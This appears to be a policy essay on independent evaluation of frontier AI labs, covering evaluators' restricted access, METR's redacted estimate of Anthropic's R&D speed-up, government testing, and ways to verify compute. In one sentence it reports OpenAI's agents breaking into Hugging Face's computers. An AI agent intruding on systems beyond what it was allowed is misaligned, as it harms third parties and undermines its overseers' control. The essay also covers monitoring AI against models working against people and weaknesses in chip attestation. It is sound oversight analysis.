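Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

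Transluce's restriction on internal-only models matters most for the race because those models show where a developer really stands, and rivals and the public will learn nothing about them from Transluce's report. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's members can act on it, but they are not outsiders.

Apollo Research accepted a different restriction, which bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a careless remark from becoming a public finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff could provide. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

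This right to describe the limits of an assessment, which Apollo calls meta-transparency, has already been useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can work against people or whether the safeguards would detect it. If Apollo had no right to explain this, its final report could have looked reassuring just because Apollo found nothing.

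An evaluator also has to consider whether a company will invite it back. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR openly acknowledged the pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that report, it let companies withdraw without a public announcement and challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which rivals would need to judge how close they are.

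### What METR found at Anthropic

The most revealing inspection so far concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

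Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index combining many tests, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

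METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

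His argument is plausible, because a competitor that knew which bottlenecks had and hadn't slowed Anthropic could avoid months of wasted work. But in Bostrom's terms, the redactions removed the data and left the idea. Any competitor can still read that using AI for research has probably doubled the pace of progress at a leading company, and that there is no obvious obstacle to speeding it up further. OpenAI would know this from its own work, but a company further behind, deciding how much to invest in automation, might not.

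The assessment is also little help in judging whether Anthropic is keeping to any particular speed. Checking compliance with an agreement to pace AI development would mean distinguishing a company that kept its promise from one going 50% faster, and a range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide for that. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been more useful, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

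METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows what an inspector can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, according to Brinsa. The public wording matched the company's best guess, so a ban on false statements would hardly have caught it, but it left readers thinking the company was further from a twofold speedup than it was.

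The threshold mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats such a speed-up as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic also had newer models by then.

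In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. An evaluator that publishes such criticism is easier to believe when it finds that a risk is low.

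### What governments see

The American government can often examine a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give this access to the institute now called CAISI, and a June 2026 executive order called for voluntary access up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, because the government has also used export controls and requests to hold models back.

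Government testers can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which no company or non-profit could easily do. But access shortly before release reveals little about models a company uses only internally, or about how fast the company is progressing. The government also wanted Mythos for its own operations, so a Chinese official would have little reason to believe an American assurance that a model was harmless. The public can't judge the testing either, because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework in early November.

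The White House accord of September adds a pledge but no new powers. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its pilot fulfills this pledge, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does, which suggests that the accord requires little.

The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauded. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing could check part of the story against its own records, and the admission would be fairly credible because it would be embarrassing. But a caller can lie, and the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon,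 China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. Nor could either side use a hotline to verify how fast the other is developing AI.

### Verifying computing power

Computing power is the most promising thing to verify, because an outsider can estimate it without seeing a company's code or learning how it trains its models. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the run uses, and the run's length. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run that uses 40% of their speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold.

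Epoch AI already estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, building permits and other public records. Software can also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a five-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such a tool, which customers could choose to install.

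But as Brundage noted, a map of the hardware doesn't show what its owners use it for. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Training used to look distinctive because thousands of chips had to exchange data constantly, but in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers. An agreement to slow training is therefore hard to monitor from outside the building.

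Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that nobody can turn back into the model.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run and declares the run to the inspector.
3. The inspector picks chips at random and checks that their fingerprints match a declared run, by repeating small parts of it.

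The developer could keep the record on its own premises and let a sealed computer repeat the work, so that the inspector would learn only whether the fingerprints matched. If a company secretly diverted 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But these checks would miss chips in a data centre that the inspector didn't know about. Someone would therefore have to track chips from the factory onwards, and smugglers have already moved many advanced chips to China.

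Nobody operates such a system at the scale of a frontier model. Chips in use don't keep these fingerprints, and two chips that repeat the same calculation can round numbers slightly differently, so an exact comparison can fail. Nvidia's chips can already confirm in a signed report that they are running in a protected mode. However, the TEE.fail attack, demonstrated in October 2025, lets someone with physical access to a server defeat this protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. This weakness is serious when the party being checked owns the data center and therefore has that access.

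Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would require much less trust. They let a developer prove that it carried out a certain calculation without revealing anything else about the calculation. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. A system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024 took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

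Even perfect verification of computing power would not show how capable a model was. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company that kept its computing power constant for 16 months could match the gain from quadrupling it. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power, so a limit on that growth might not have affected it.

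Companies that want to show restraint could soon declare their chips and large training runs, and let an embedded evaluator compare the declarations with internal records. This would work between companies that accept the same evaluator, but not between the United States and China, because each side would suspect the evaluator of spying.

### What the public loses

When only inspectors see the evidence, everyone else has to trust their judgement. METR acknowledged that its redacted assessment made readers rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Its staff were not unanimous, and a reader who could see the redacted evidence might have agreed with the minority. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work, but readers can't check whether the review was enough without seeing the evidence.

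Caveats also tend to get lost when a conclusion is repeated without its evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had made the claim only for well-specified tasks and was unsure how far it applied to other work.

Redactions deprive outside researchers of the chance to catch mistakes. They also hide which parts of AI research are speeding up, information researchers could use to study what is likely to go wrong next. A few evaluators can't replace the thousands of researchers Kokotajlo wanted to involve, and those evaluators may share the same blind spots. Legislators are also asked to act on conclusions they can't examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions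 as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

Some of this loss is avoidable. A second evaluator could review the same evidence and report whether it agreed, without revealing any of the evidence to competitors. Companies could also agree to lift redactions after a fixed time. If followers are four to eight months behind, most details of how Anthropic worked in October 2026 will be of little use to them by the end of 2027, but still useful to researchers and legislators. A company that still refused to publish then would find it harder to justify the refusal by citing competition.

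If evaluators have the right to report what a company withheld, readers can also learn more from a missing result. Readers of an ordinary system card can't tell whether a missing result was bad, secret or never measured. If an evaluator reports that it asked for a result and the company refused, readers know that the result exists or that the company didn't want anyone to look for it. They still can't tell a dangerous result from a valuable trade secret, but the evaluator can if the company let it see the result before redacting it.
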